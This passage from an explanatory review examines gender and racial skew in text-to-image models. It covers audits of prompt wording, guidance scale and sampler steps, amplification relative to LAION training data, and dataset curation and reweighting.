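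The clusters can be compared only loosely with labour statistics, because a cluster counts as "woman" if that word is common among its prompts, and some pictures of women surely fall in other clusters. Luccioni and colleagues also used a cruder measure, based on an automatic captioning program. Of the captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that mentioned a gender, 38% mentioned a woman, whereas women made up 47% of the workforce data. The two methods have different weaknesses, but both gave a lower share of women than the workforce data. The captions never described anyone as non-binary, so they could not have detected a change in how often the models drew non-binary people.

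In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupations and ten descriptions such as "an attractive person" and "a poor person". To label the occupational portraits, they averaged CLIP's encodings of photographs of people who identified with each demographic category, then gave each generated face the category with the closest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women were only a slight majority of real flight attendants. Most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the chefs were white, although in the United States a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white.

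The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so its labels partly reflect how the model itself groups faces and may differ from what viewers would see. The method also had only three racial categories, white, Black and Asian, so it had to put every Latino-looking or Middle Eastern-looking face into one of them. These labeling problems alone probably don't explain a gap of 43 points.

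The model showed a related default when prompts didn't mention people. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a front door without naming a location, 99% of the images were closer to the model's North American doors than to its Asian or African ones. The figure for backyards was 100%.

They also tried to remove stereotypes by rewording the prompt, and often failed. Adding "from diverse cultures" gave a wider range of software developers and flight attendants, but the faces for "terrorist" kept their Middle Eastern features. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. A prompt for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or a broken-down building. The paper presents these as examples, mostly without counts, so it doesn't establish how often rewording works. It does show that the failures aren't due to a lack of such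 pictures on the web, because Google's image search returned African men in front of ornate houses.

### Asking for the opposite of the stereotype

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They used a language model to turn each stereotype from two written collections into three prompts for the same scene. In one set, the first prompt was "a mover helping with relocation", and the other two replaced "a mover" with "a man mover" and "a woman mover". The first prompt tests what the model draws by default, and the other two test whether it draws what is specified. They generated three images from each prompt with Alibaba's Qwen-Image and used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to identify which version each image showed.

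For plain prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%; the rest showed neither clearly. It fulfilled 72% of requests that agreed with a stereotype and 48% of those that went against one. The gap was widest when all three plain images showed the stereotype. In those cases, Qwen-Image fulfilled 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite, and it drew the stereotype in 31% of the images meant to show the opposite. In the sample, every image meant to show a woman mover showed a man.

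The 52% is not a rate for prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 sets on the grounds that their plain prompts leaned towards the stereotype on Qwen-Image. By the main judge's ratings, only about a third of the original sets leaned that way. Selecting sets on noisy results also exaggerates the lean somewhat. With fresh seeds, 61% of a sample of kept sets still leaned towards the stereotype, against 9% of rejected ones, so most of the pattern is real. A stricter judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" much more often and put the default at 37% against 3.5%.

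This selection affects the finding about requests less. Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 3, which had played no part in choosing the sets, and grouped the sets by the strength of that model's own defaults. The gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero, where there was no default, to 58.6 points, where the default was strongest. This correlation doesn't establish that the defaults cause the failures, because some attributes may be hard to draw in a given scene, which would produce both a lopsided default and failed requests.

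Disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status are hard to see in any scene. The judges could rarely tell the two requested versions apart, so a low rate of stereotypes for these attributes may only mean that nobody could recognise them. An audit based on images can show little about these groups.

Automatic prompt rewriting helped only when the rewriting model was told which stereotype to avoid. Dai and colleagues asked a language model to make each plain prompt less stereotypical, then scored the resulting images for bias and faithfulness to the scene. The combined score out of 100 fell by 0.8 points. When they also named the stereotype that the prompt evoked, the score rose by 8.6 points, with rewrites such as "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender." This gain is uncertain because the same model wrote the rewrites and judged the images, and an independent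 judge found no significant improvement in the combined score on a smaller sample.

### Moving the same job to another scene

Most audits use bare prompts such as "a photo of a nurse", but people often describe a scene in their prompts. If the link between nurses and women came mainly from pictures of hospital wards, models might draw nurses in a park more evenly as men and women. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextBias* for 92 occupations on FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. They wrote 1,656 prompts that gave each occupation no setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one, and generated ten images per prompt with each model, 66,240 in all. A vision-language model recorded 30 features of each image, from gender and clothing to camera angle. On a sample of 1,200 images, its answers matched the consensus of three human annotators 83% of the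 time.

For many occupations, the setting had almost no effect on gender. Across all settings, 99% of nurses and 98–100% of dancers were women in every model, while 94–100% of mechanics and 97–100% of carpenters were men. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples for their stability, so they don't show how common such stability is.

Their summary measure covers every occupation. It is zero when all the possible labels for a feature are equally common and one when a single label takes every image:

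$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. With two gender labels, an even split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.53.

Averaged over all features and models, the score for the pooled images rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one. But when Kolli and colleagues computed the score for each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. A new setting can weaken the stereotype for one job while making the whole collection more uniform. Suppose a model draws only women as nurses and only men as mechanics, in equal numbers, and that moving them to a park makes 40% of the nurses men but leaves the mechanics unchanged. The nurses are then more varied, but the pooled images go from an even split to 70% men. Kolli and colleagues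 interpret their result this way, as different occupations drifting towards a shared default.

They also report that 93% of the links between occupations and labels held under changes in phrasing and in the particular place or activity. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a link counted as holding if a statistical test found no significant change. The average label appeared in only about 1% of images, and at that rate such a test would miss most changes.

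### How far wording can move the same weights

Much smaller changes in wording can also matter. Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of the face of "a person", "one person", "an individual" and "a human being", and the gender balance differed markedly between these near-synonyms. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that adding an emotion to the prompt made the faces older in all eight models.

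Gupta and Brown gave each occupation five neutral phrasings and measured how much the share of men varied between them. The average standard deviation was 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium, which they interpret as newer versions being more sensitive to wording. But they used only 20 images per phrasing. If the images were independent and the true share were half, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance variation is also larger near half than near 100%, so some of the increase may reflect the newer model's more balanced shares.

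Plitsis and colleagues built a program to find the wordings that matter most. Their bias-guided prompt search has a language model write a prompt word by word, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step it considers many continuations $s$ and keeps those with the highest score:

$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i(a \mid s)\right)$$

The first term is high for natural-sounding text. The second uses the probability that the picture will show the target group $a$, averaged over $K$ random starts. A small classifier estimates this probability from the image model's internal values partway through generation. The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours bias. Because the classifier needs those internal values, an outsider can run this search only on open weights, where it takes about 2.4 minutes per prompt on a data-centre card. Anyone who wanted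 skewed pictures could also use the search.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 58% of artists as men. Adding "focusing intently" to the prompt raised that share to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" instead produced 84% women. For scientists, adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

Some of the prompts are less neutral than these. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed gender, about one in six at the strong setting for this model, but one describing an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl" remained. A model that draws a woman there is arguably following the prompt. Words like "focusing" don't hint at gender, so they are better evidence of a hidden skew.

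The search also has to beat simply asking the language model for prompts that subtly favour men or women while still appearing neutral, which takes much less computation. The table gives the shares of men and women in the resulting images, using the best search setting for each model.

| Model | Ordinary prompts: men / women | Written to favour men: men | Search for men: men | Written to favour women: women | Search for women: women |
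|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69% / 27% | 85% | 91% | 46% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 68% / 28% | 91% | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 73% / 25% | 90% | 95% | 50% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51% / 31% | 79% | 71% | 47% | 36% |
| FLUX | 55% / 42% | 81% | 68% | 68% | 53% |

On the three older models, the search was clearly better than the language model alone at finding prompts that produce women, which the language model did badly. On the two newest models, the search did worse for both women and men. Plitsis and colleagues ran it on those models with one random start per candidate instead of ten to save computing time, which may explain the worse results. Either way, an auditor of a current model could do better by asking a language model for biased prompts.

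The same weights can therefore produce mostly men or mostly women, depending on who writes the prompts. With prompts that stated no gender, FLUX's output ranged from 81% men to 68% women. A developer who publishes one figure for a checkpoint has measured it on one list of prompts, and people will write their own after release.

The search also found bias in a debiased version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This version drew 49% men on standard occupation prompts, but 76% on prompts found by the search. The search failed to find prompts that drew more women. Its prompts meant to do so gave 42% women, compared with 51% on the standard prompts.

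### Whether newer models do better

The share of men a model draws depends heavily on the prompts. In Gupta and Brown's audit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 77% men and version 3 Medium drew 70%, while a version between them drew 81%. Plitsis and colleagues tested version 1.5 on a standard list of occupations and got 53% men. They explain that the list mixes jobs the model tends to draw as male with jobs it tends to draw as female, so the biases cancel out in the average.

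This cancelling may also explain a more favourable result in *BiasIG* (2026), which covers eight open models and finds all of them except Stable Diffusion 1.5 fairly balanced on sex. But a model that drew every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man would also look balanced on average, and Kolli and colleagues found almost exactly that pattern in four recent models. To compare generations, an auditor should measure the gap for each occupation before averaging. When Gupta and Brown did so with parity as the reference, the average gap did not shrink between Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9 points) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (29.1 points).

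There is less evidence of progress on race. *BiasIG* reports that the newer models still produce too little racial diversity. In Gupta and Brown's images, DeepFace labelled 57% of faces white for the oldest version and 62% for the newest. Given DeepFace's error rate on race, the rise may not be real, but nothing suggests that the share of white faces has fallen.

Newer models may follow requests somewhat better. Dai and colleagues found that, on plain prompts, Qwen-Image matched the described scene in 87.5% of images, compared with 77.9% for the older Stable Diffusion 3. Where defaults were strongest, Qwen-Image also had a smaller gap between requests for and against the stereotype, at about 43 points compared with 59, though each model's figure comes from a different group of prompts. Better prompt-following helps a user who asks for a woman mover, but not one who types only "a mover". On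 plain prompts, Qwen-Image's average stereotype rating was slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 3's, at 3.39 compared with 3.22 out of 5.

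## Whether models exaggerate the bias in their data

Audits that compare a model's images with an even split or with labour statistics can't show whether the model copied a skew from its training pictures or made it worse. If a setting made it worse, users can reduce the skew themselves by changing that setting.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with LAION, the public dataset they were trained on. The paradox is that training rewards a model for matching its data, so there is no obvious reason for it to exaggerate the bias in that data.

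### Measuring amplification

For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues randomly sampled 500 LAION images whose captions named the job. They also generated 500 images from each of four prompts: a photo of the worker's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the worker smiling and a photo of the worker at work. They used CLIP to label the faces in both sets as women or men, and dropped the unclear ones. CLIP's labels matched the majority of seven human raters on 98% of 200 sampled images.

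If women make up $G$ per cent of the generated images and $T$ per cent of the training pictures for a job, its amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive $A$ means the output is further from an even split than the training data. If women appear in 30% of the training pictures and 20% of the generated ones, $A$ is 30 − 20 = 10 points. Seshadri and colleagues left out any job that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other.

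By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew in its data by 12.57 points on average.

### Why most of the gap disappears

Much of that figure comes from comparing short prompts with captions that contain more information. In the sample, 59.5% of captions revealed a gender through a word, a pronoun or a first name, which the test prompts never did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of captions for women revealed gender, compared with 30% for men.

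Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. At those rates, they would make up about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't reveal a gender. The prompt for a mechanic's face produced 1.6% women, so comparing it with only those captions would reduce the amplification from 16 points to about 7 without any change to the model.

Captions also use words in senses that the prompts don't evoke. A "president" in LAION may run a company or a charity, while Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state, often an American one. To correct for this, Seshadri and colleagues replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The two corrections work best together:

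| Training pictures used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample naming the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only captions that reveal no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remaining exaggeration depends on the prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points with the prompt for a photo of a face, which could be due to chance, and 8.72 points with the prompt for a portrait photo, which is too large to be due to chance.

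Seshadri and colleagues also tried the reverse, using the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. But some captions state the person's gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time, so the figure for captions that reveal no gender, 2.05 points, is more informative. Paraphrased captions gave similar results (0.69 points overall and 2.49 for those that reveal no gender), so the model wasn't simply reproducing pictures it had memorised.

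An earlier audit, Fair Diffusion, did find amplification. Its choice of training pictures may also explain this result, since it selected them by how well they matched the prompt and ignored their captions.

### What the smaller figure excuses

These results suggest that training mostly doesn't make the skew worse, but the output is still skewed. Someone who asks for a mechanic's face gets a man 98% of the time, whichever captions an auditor counts. The developer also chose the data and the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type, which could further narrow the gap between the bias in the data and in the output. They also note that preserving a bias without amplifying it may still be undesirable.

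Users are more likely to compare the images with the world than with LAION, and the gap between the images and the world is much larger. Gupta and Brown found that women appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images 27.1 percentage points less often than in the US workforce, averaged over 20 occupations. The gap was 31.2 points for Stable Diffusion XL and 20.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They call this gap "amplification" as well.

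The average of 4.35 points also omits occupations that leaned one way in the data and the other way in the output. In version 1.4, nine occupations did this on all four prompts. Women made up 52.6% of painters in the training sample but, on average, 17.5% of painters in the output. Surgeons reversed on three prompts, and for two of those, women were 30.2% of surgeons in the data but 82.5% in the output. Omitting these reversals is reasonable because they don't fit the definition of amplification, but they are also the cases that the training data explains worst. One possible source is CLIP's separate training data.

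### How guidance sharpens a majority

Seshadri and colleagues kept the guidance scale at its default of 7.5, so their study can't separate its effect from that of the weights. The usual method, called classifier-free guidance, combines the two noise estimates that the program makes at each step:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

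Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the empty-prompt terms cancel and guidance is off. Higher values exaggerate whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. (Some papers write the factor as $1 + w$, so their zero is the one used here.)

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the distribution that this formula aims at:

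$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

The term $p(x)$ is how common a picture is without any prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the picture. The exponent therefore gives more weight to a good fit as $w$ rises.

In an idealised case, pictures of doctors differ only in whether they show a man or a woman, and the model draws both equally often when it has no prompt. Suppose that with guidance off it draws men 70% of the time for "a doctor". The odds are then 7 to 3, and guidance raises them to the power $w$:

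| Guidance scale | Odds of a man | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 : 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 49 : 9 | about 84% |
| 3 | 343 : 27 | about 93% |

Real samplers follow this only loosely. At a scale of 7.5 the formula would give more than 99% men, yet for many of the jobs that Seshadri and colleagues tested, the pictures still showed a mix of men and women at that setting. One reason is that the program sharpens the distribution separately at every noise level, which is not the same as sharpening the distribution of finished pictures. Real pictures also differ in much more than gender, and the network's estimates contain errors.

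The assumption of equal numbers without a prompt matters too. If $p(a)$ is a group's share without a prompt and $p(a \mid c)$ its share with the prompt and guidance off, the idealised result is

$$p_w(a \mid c) \propto p(a)^{1-w}\,p(a \mid c)^w$$

Guidance can create a majority where there was none. Suppose the model draws 63% women without a prompt and an even split for "an accountant". Men then make up a larger share of its accountants (50%) than of the people it draws without a prompt (37%), and guidance exaggerates that difference. At $w = 2$, 63% of the accountants are men.

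### Measured effects of the guidance scale

Kim and colleagues measured the share of women in images of 33 occupations at five guidance scales per model. In the 9-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 klein, the gap between the highest and lowest share averaged 15.9 percentage points across the occupations.

They also trained a small model on coloured digits, where they knew the exact ratios in the data. With guidance off, the output was within 2 points of those ratios, and the gap widened as the guidance scale rose. About two-thirds of that widening happened between the two lowest settings. A user who lowers the scale slightly may therefore see little change in skew, and the settings that would change it most also reduce picture quality.

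Kim and colleagues tested 25 occupations, with four prompts each, to see whether more guidance increased the share of the gender that holds most jobs in that occupation in the United States. On FLUX.2, that share increased in 96.2% of cases for occupations held mostly by men, but in 39.6% for those held mostly by women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

Kim and colleagues give the same explanation as in the accountant example, that both models lean towards women without a prompt. On FLUX.2, images of a job tended to show fewer women as guidance rose if they started below about 63% women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the dividing line was 61%. When the researchers tested this by shifting the empty prompt towards men, the dividing lines moved to 50% and 52% and the lopsidedness shrank, which is good evidence that the empty prompt contributes to it. They suggest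 that the lean towards women may be a by-product of developers rebalancing their data. If so, guidance turned a correction for women into a push towards men. This is a guess, because neither developer has published its data.

FLUX models can still overrepresent women in some jobs. In their audit of five models, Girrbach and colleagues found that in jobs where most workers are women, the FLUX models more often overstated than understated women's share, while the Stable Diffusion models more often understated it. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because Girrbach and colleagues compared the images with the real workforce, while Kim and colleagues compared low guidance with high guidance.

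For race, guidance didn't reliably favour the majority. On Stable Diffusion 3, more guidance increased the largest racial group's share among authors but reduced it among singers and scientists. Some occupations also moved closer to an even gender split.

Changing the guidance scale can still shift a model's gender balance after a debiasing edit. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that such edits had made more balanced at a scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women still varied by an average of 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other. Users can therefore undo part of a correction without retraining the model, probably without knowing it. A developer could test a model at many scales before release, but would have to generate a separate set of images for each one. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image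 Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes reducing this work by estimating the shares with a simplified model of the generation process.

### Steps and added noise

Other sampler settings also matter. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only how they turned noise into pictures. One set of models had learned from handwritten digits, most of which had a background colour specific to the digit. Another had learned from faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Roos and colleagues counted how many generated images followed the pattern in the training data.

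The models followed the pattern less often than their training data did when guidance was low or steps were few, and more often when either was increased. In the largest reported effect, changing only the number of steps moved the share of digits with the expected colour from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. The paper gives conflicting figures for how strong the pattern was in that model's data, and describes the face data as 95% biased in some places and 99.5% in others. The point at which the models begin to amplify the bias instead of reducing it is therefore less certain than the direction of the trend.

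The test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 used one prompt, "A portrait photo of a lawyer", with between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps grew, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. A score for picture quality levelled off well before the skew did, so a user could perhaps use fewer steps and lose little quality. Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in LAION, so the result shows that the number of steps affects the skew but doesn't show whether the model amplifies the bias in its data.

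It is unclear why the number of steps matters. Roos and colleagues had expected that adding fresh noise during generation would produce more rare cases, but in the digit models more noise strengthened the bias. The number of steps affected those models only when the sampler added noise, but it affected Stable Diffusion even without added noise. The researchers suggest that when there are few steps, the coarse early ones introduce errors that push some pictures away from the typical case.

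One result supports the view that guidance pushes a model's output away from the average. In the version with ten colours, most of the nines in the training data had a grey background, and grey is roughly the average of the other colours. Under strong guidance, the model stopped drawing nines on grey.

### Training later models on generated images

Generated pictures spread across the web and can end up in later training data, which can compound the bias. In the idealised doctor example, a guidance scale of 2 produces 84% men. A model trained only on that output would produce about 97% men at the same scale.

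In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on generated pictures makes later models more biased. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures for the captions in two existing collections, CC3M (about 2.8 million usable pictures) and the smaller COCO. They replaced from 0% to 100% of the real pictures with generated ones, in steps of 20%, and trained new models on each mixture. On CC3M they trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and on COCO they trained two models that write captions.

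The results were mixed. As the share of generated pictures grew, OpenCLIP's accuracy at finding the picture for a caption differed more between age groups, less between women and men, and by the same amount between lighter and darker skin tones. About half of the comparisons for OpenCLIP showed no clear trend. One captioning model's score for skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while the other's was 2.2 both with no generated pictures and with only generated pictures.

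Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The datasets of real images were already skewed, perhaps in much the same way as the generated images that replaced them. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, so the new models could learn less from them about gender and age. Better image generators would draw those faces clearly and remove this accidental benefit.

This experiment is only weak evidence against compounding in image generators, because none of the later models generated images. Chen and colleagues also used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under similar conditions. Pictures people make from shorter prompts could be more skewed.

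DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, already contains a small version of this loop. Its prior preservation term trains a model on about 1,000 of its own pictures to keep it from drifting. If the program generates those pictures with guidance on, the model could learn the proportions that guidance has exaggerated, and guidance would then exaggerate them again. The term may therefore preserve a model's original balance less well than it seems to.

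### Dividing the skew between data, prompts and settings

The table compares the training sample and output from Seshadri and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the 2025 US workforce figures that Kim and colleagues used. The pictures are several years older than the workforce figures and come from many countries, so small differences mean little.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Women in training sample | Women in output, lowest to highest of four prompts |
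|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 33% | 15% | 2–12% |
| Scientist | 49% | 33% | 23–29% |
| Engineer | 19% | 21% | 0–3% |
| Doctor | 42% | 41% | 4–58% |
| Nurse | 87% | 89% | 100% |

Women's share of images of chief executives and scientists is lower in the models' output than in the workforce, and most of that gap is already present in the training data. For engineers, women's share of the training data is close to their share of the workforce, and the gap appears only in the output. Captions that point out women engineers may explain part of it, and guidance may explain some of the rest. For doctors, changing only the wording of the prompt takes the output from almost no women to a majority, with the same weights, guidance scale and number of steps.

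On a larger scale, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in nearly all of an earlier LAION collection. For words such as "sailor" or "client", they compared the share of women in pictures whose captions contain the word with the share in Stable Diffusion's output for the same word. A straight line fitted to the data shares accounted for 63–64% of the variation in the output of versions 1.1 and 1.4. This firmly links the direction and relative size of the skew to the data, but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every skew would fit a straight line just as well. The remaining variation could come from indirect links between words, the way the model learns, or differences between this collection and the one used to train Stable Diffusion.

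The data therefore largely determines which way a job leans. About two-thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (8.2 of 12.57 points) comes from the mismatch between captions and prompts. It isn't yet known how much of the remaining 4.35 points is due to guidance, because Seshadri and colleagues didn't repeat their test at other guidance scales. The FLUX.2 results suggest that guidance could account for a large part, though they come from a different model. These contributions can't be added up, because guidance strengthens whatever lean the data and the wording have already produced.

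A developer could recommend the lowest guidance scale that gives acceptable pictures as the default, and publish the shares at several scales.

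## What dataset curation changes

Training data largely determines a model's biases, so a developer's most direct remedy is to change that data before training. Developers can remove images, give some more weight than others, or rewrite captions. Such curation has reduced sexual images in the output of open-weight models. There is much less evidence that it has reduced demographic skew, and in one well-documented case, filtering out sexual and violent images made the skew worse.

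### What auditors found in LAION

LAION is a German non-profit that built its datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used the alt text that websites attach to pictures as captions, discarded pairs that matched poorly according to CLIP, and published links to the pictures instead of the pictures. LAION-400M came out in 2021 with about 400 million pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with over 5.8 billion, of which 2.3 billion had English captions.

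Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labelled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no recognisable ethnicity, so White people made up most of those who did. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, the share of Black people 51% higher and the share of Middle Eastern people 206% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower. A model trained on these pictures and captions learns which faces tend to appear with crime-related words, even though the person pictured may be a victim or a police officer.

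*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger dataset had cleaner captions. It sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, 16 million in all. A program scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and a caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger English part of LAION-5B.

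That is about five more captions in every 10,000, a relative increase of 15%. The paper gives a more cautious figure of 12%, which compares the top of the lower rate's margin of error with the bottom of the higher rate's. The difference is too large to be chance, but the dataset's larger size alone may not explain it. LAION had also relaxed its test of how well a caption must match its picture, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the expansion may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The program also counted a broad range of text as hateful, giving high scores to a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants and a line of sexual fantasy.

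LAION gave each picture a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, mainly to catch sexual content. About 6% of pictures above the recommended cut-off had a hateful caption, compared with 0.24% of those below it. But so many more pictures fell below the cut-off that they probably accounted for more than half of the hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering pictures and text together.

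### LAION's withdrawal and re-release

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B contained links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The researchers identified the images by matching file fingerprints against child-protection groups' databases. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month.

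LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links matching lists of fingerprints from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers, without opening any of the links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information. In August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, in two versions. One leaves out pictures with a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption, about 1.1% of the original. The other also leaves out most sexual images, for a total of about 3%, or 176 million pairs.

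All of these steps target illegal, private or sexual material. LAION describes no attempt to rebalance the groups shown, and removing 176 million pairs could have shifted the balance between women and men.

The re-release also didn't change copies already in use. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the data. LAION asked people who held the old version to switch to the new one, or to compare the two and delete anything the new version lacked. Models already trained on the old version remained unchanged.

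### How a filter for sexual images removed women

The clearest account of how filtering can change a model's gender balance is OpenAI's 2022 description of how it prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, a hosted model. OpenAI first trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of pictures to remove and pictures to keep. People then labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and pictures similar to those it had missed. OpenAI set a strict final threshold because it judged that training a model on more data later would be much easier than removing something the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

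To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent material. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images almost exclusively of men, while the unfiltered copy produced some of women, though fewer than of men.

A likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might be biased against pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations.

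The change in word counts seems too small to explain the change in images of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. Perhaps the losses were concentrated in certain kinds of picture, or guidance exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI gave no counts for the images of chief executives, so the size of that change is uncertain.

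### Reweighting and rebalancing

OpenAI addressed the problem by changing how much each remaining picture counted in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Multiplying the training loss on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each one twice.

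With real data, nobody has to list the affected groups. OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered collections and trained a second classifier to guess which collection a picture $x$ came from. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered collection, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because pictures like it are four times as common there. On average, the weighted loss on the filtered data then approximates the loss on the original data. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that had become scarce.

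OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the known problem cases. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the reweighted data differed by about 1% from those in the original data. But the method restores only the balance the data had before filtering, and the unfiltered model already depicted chief executives mostly as men.

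A developer could change the balance of a dataset by weighting each picture by its group's target share divided by its actual share. If 70% of pictures captioned "a doctor" show men and the target is half, pictures of women get a weight of 0.5/0.3, about 1.67, and pictures of men get 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. The developer has to set these weights separately for each occupation, because a dataset with equal numbers of men and women overall can still show mostly men in one occupation and mostly women in another. The people in the pictures also have to be labeled first, and labels for ethnicity are especially uncertain. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people check their classifier's labels, the two agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

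Reweighting is also a problem for rare groups, because giving a few pictures a large weight is like repeating them many times. OpenAI found that every training picture that its earlier models had copied outright had many near-duplicates in the data. Heavy reweighting could therefore make a model copy particular people instead of showing the variety within a group, so collecting more pictures of the group is probably better where possible.

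OpenAI later addressed a lack of diversity "at the system level" rather than by changing the training data. The fix applied whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix.

### Rewriting the captions

Recaptioning keeps the pictures and replaces some or all of the web text with descriptions written by another model. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reported that this improved image models across the board. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a captioning model wrote five descriptions of each picture, and training used the original text with 50% probability and one of the five descriptions otherwise. *i1* also found that several captions per picture worked better than one, especially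 when pictures were scarce.

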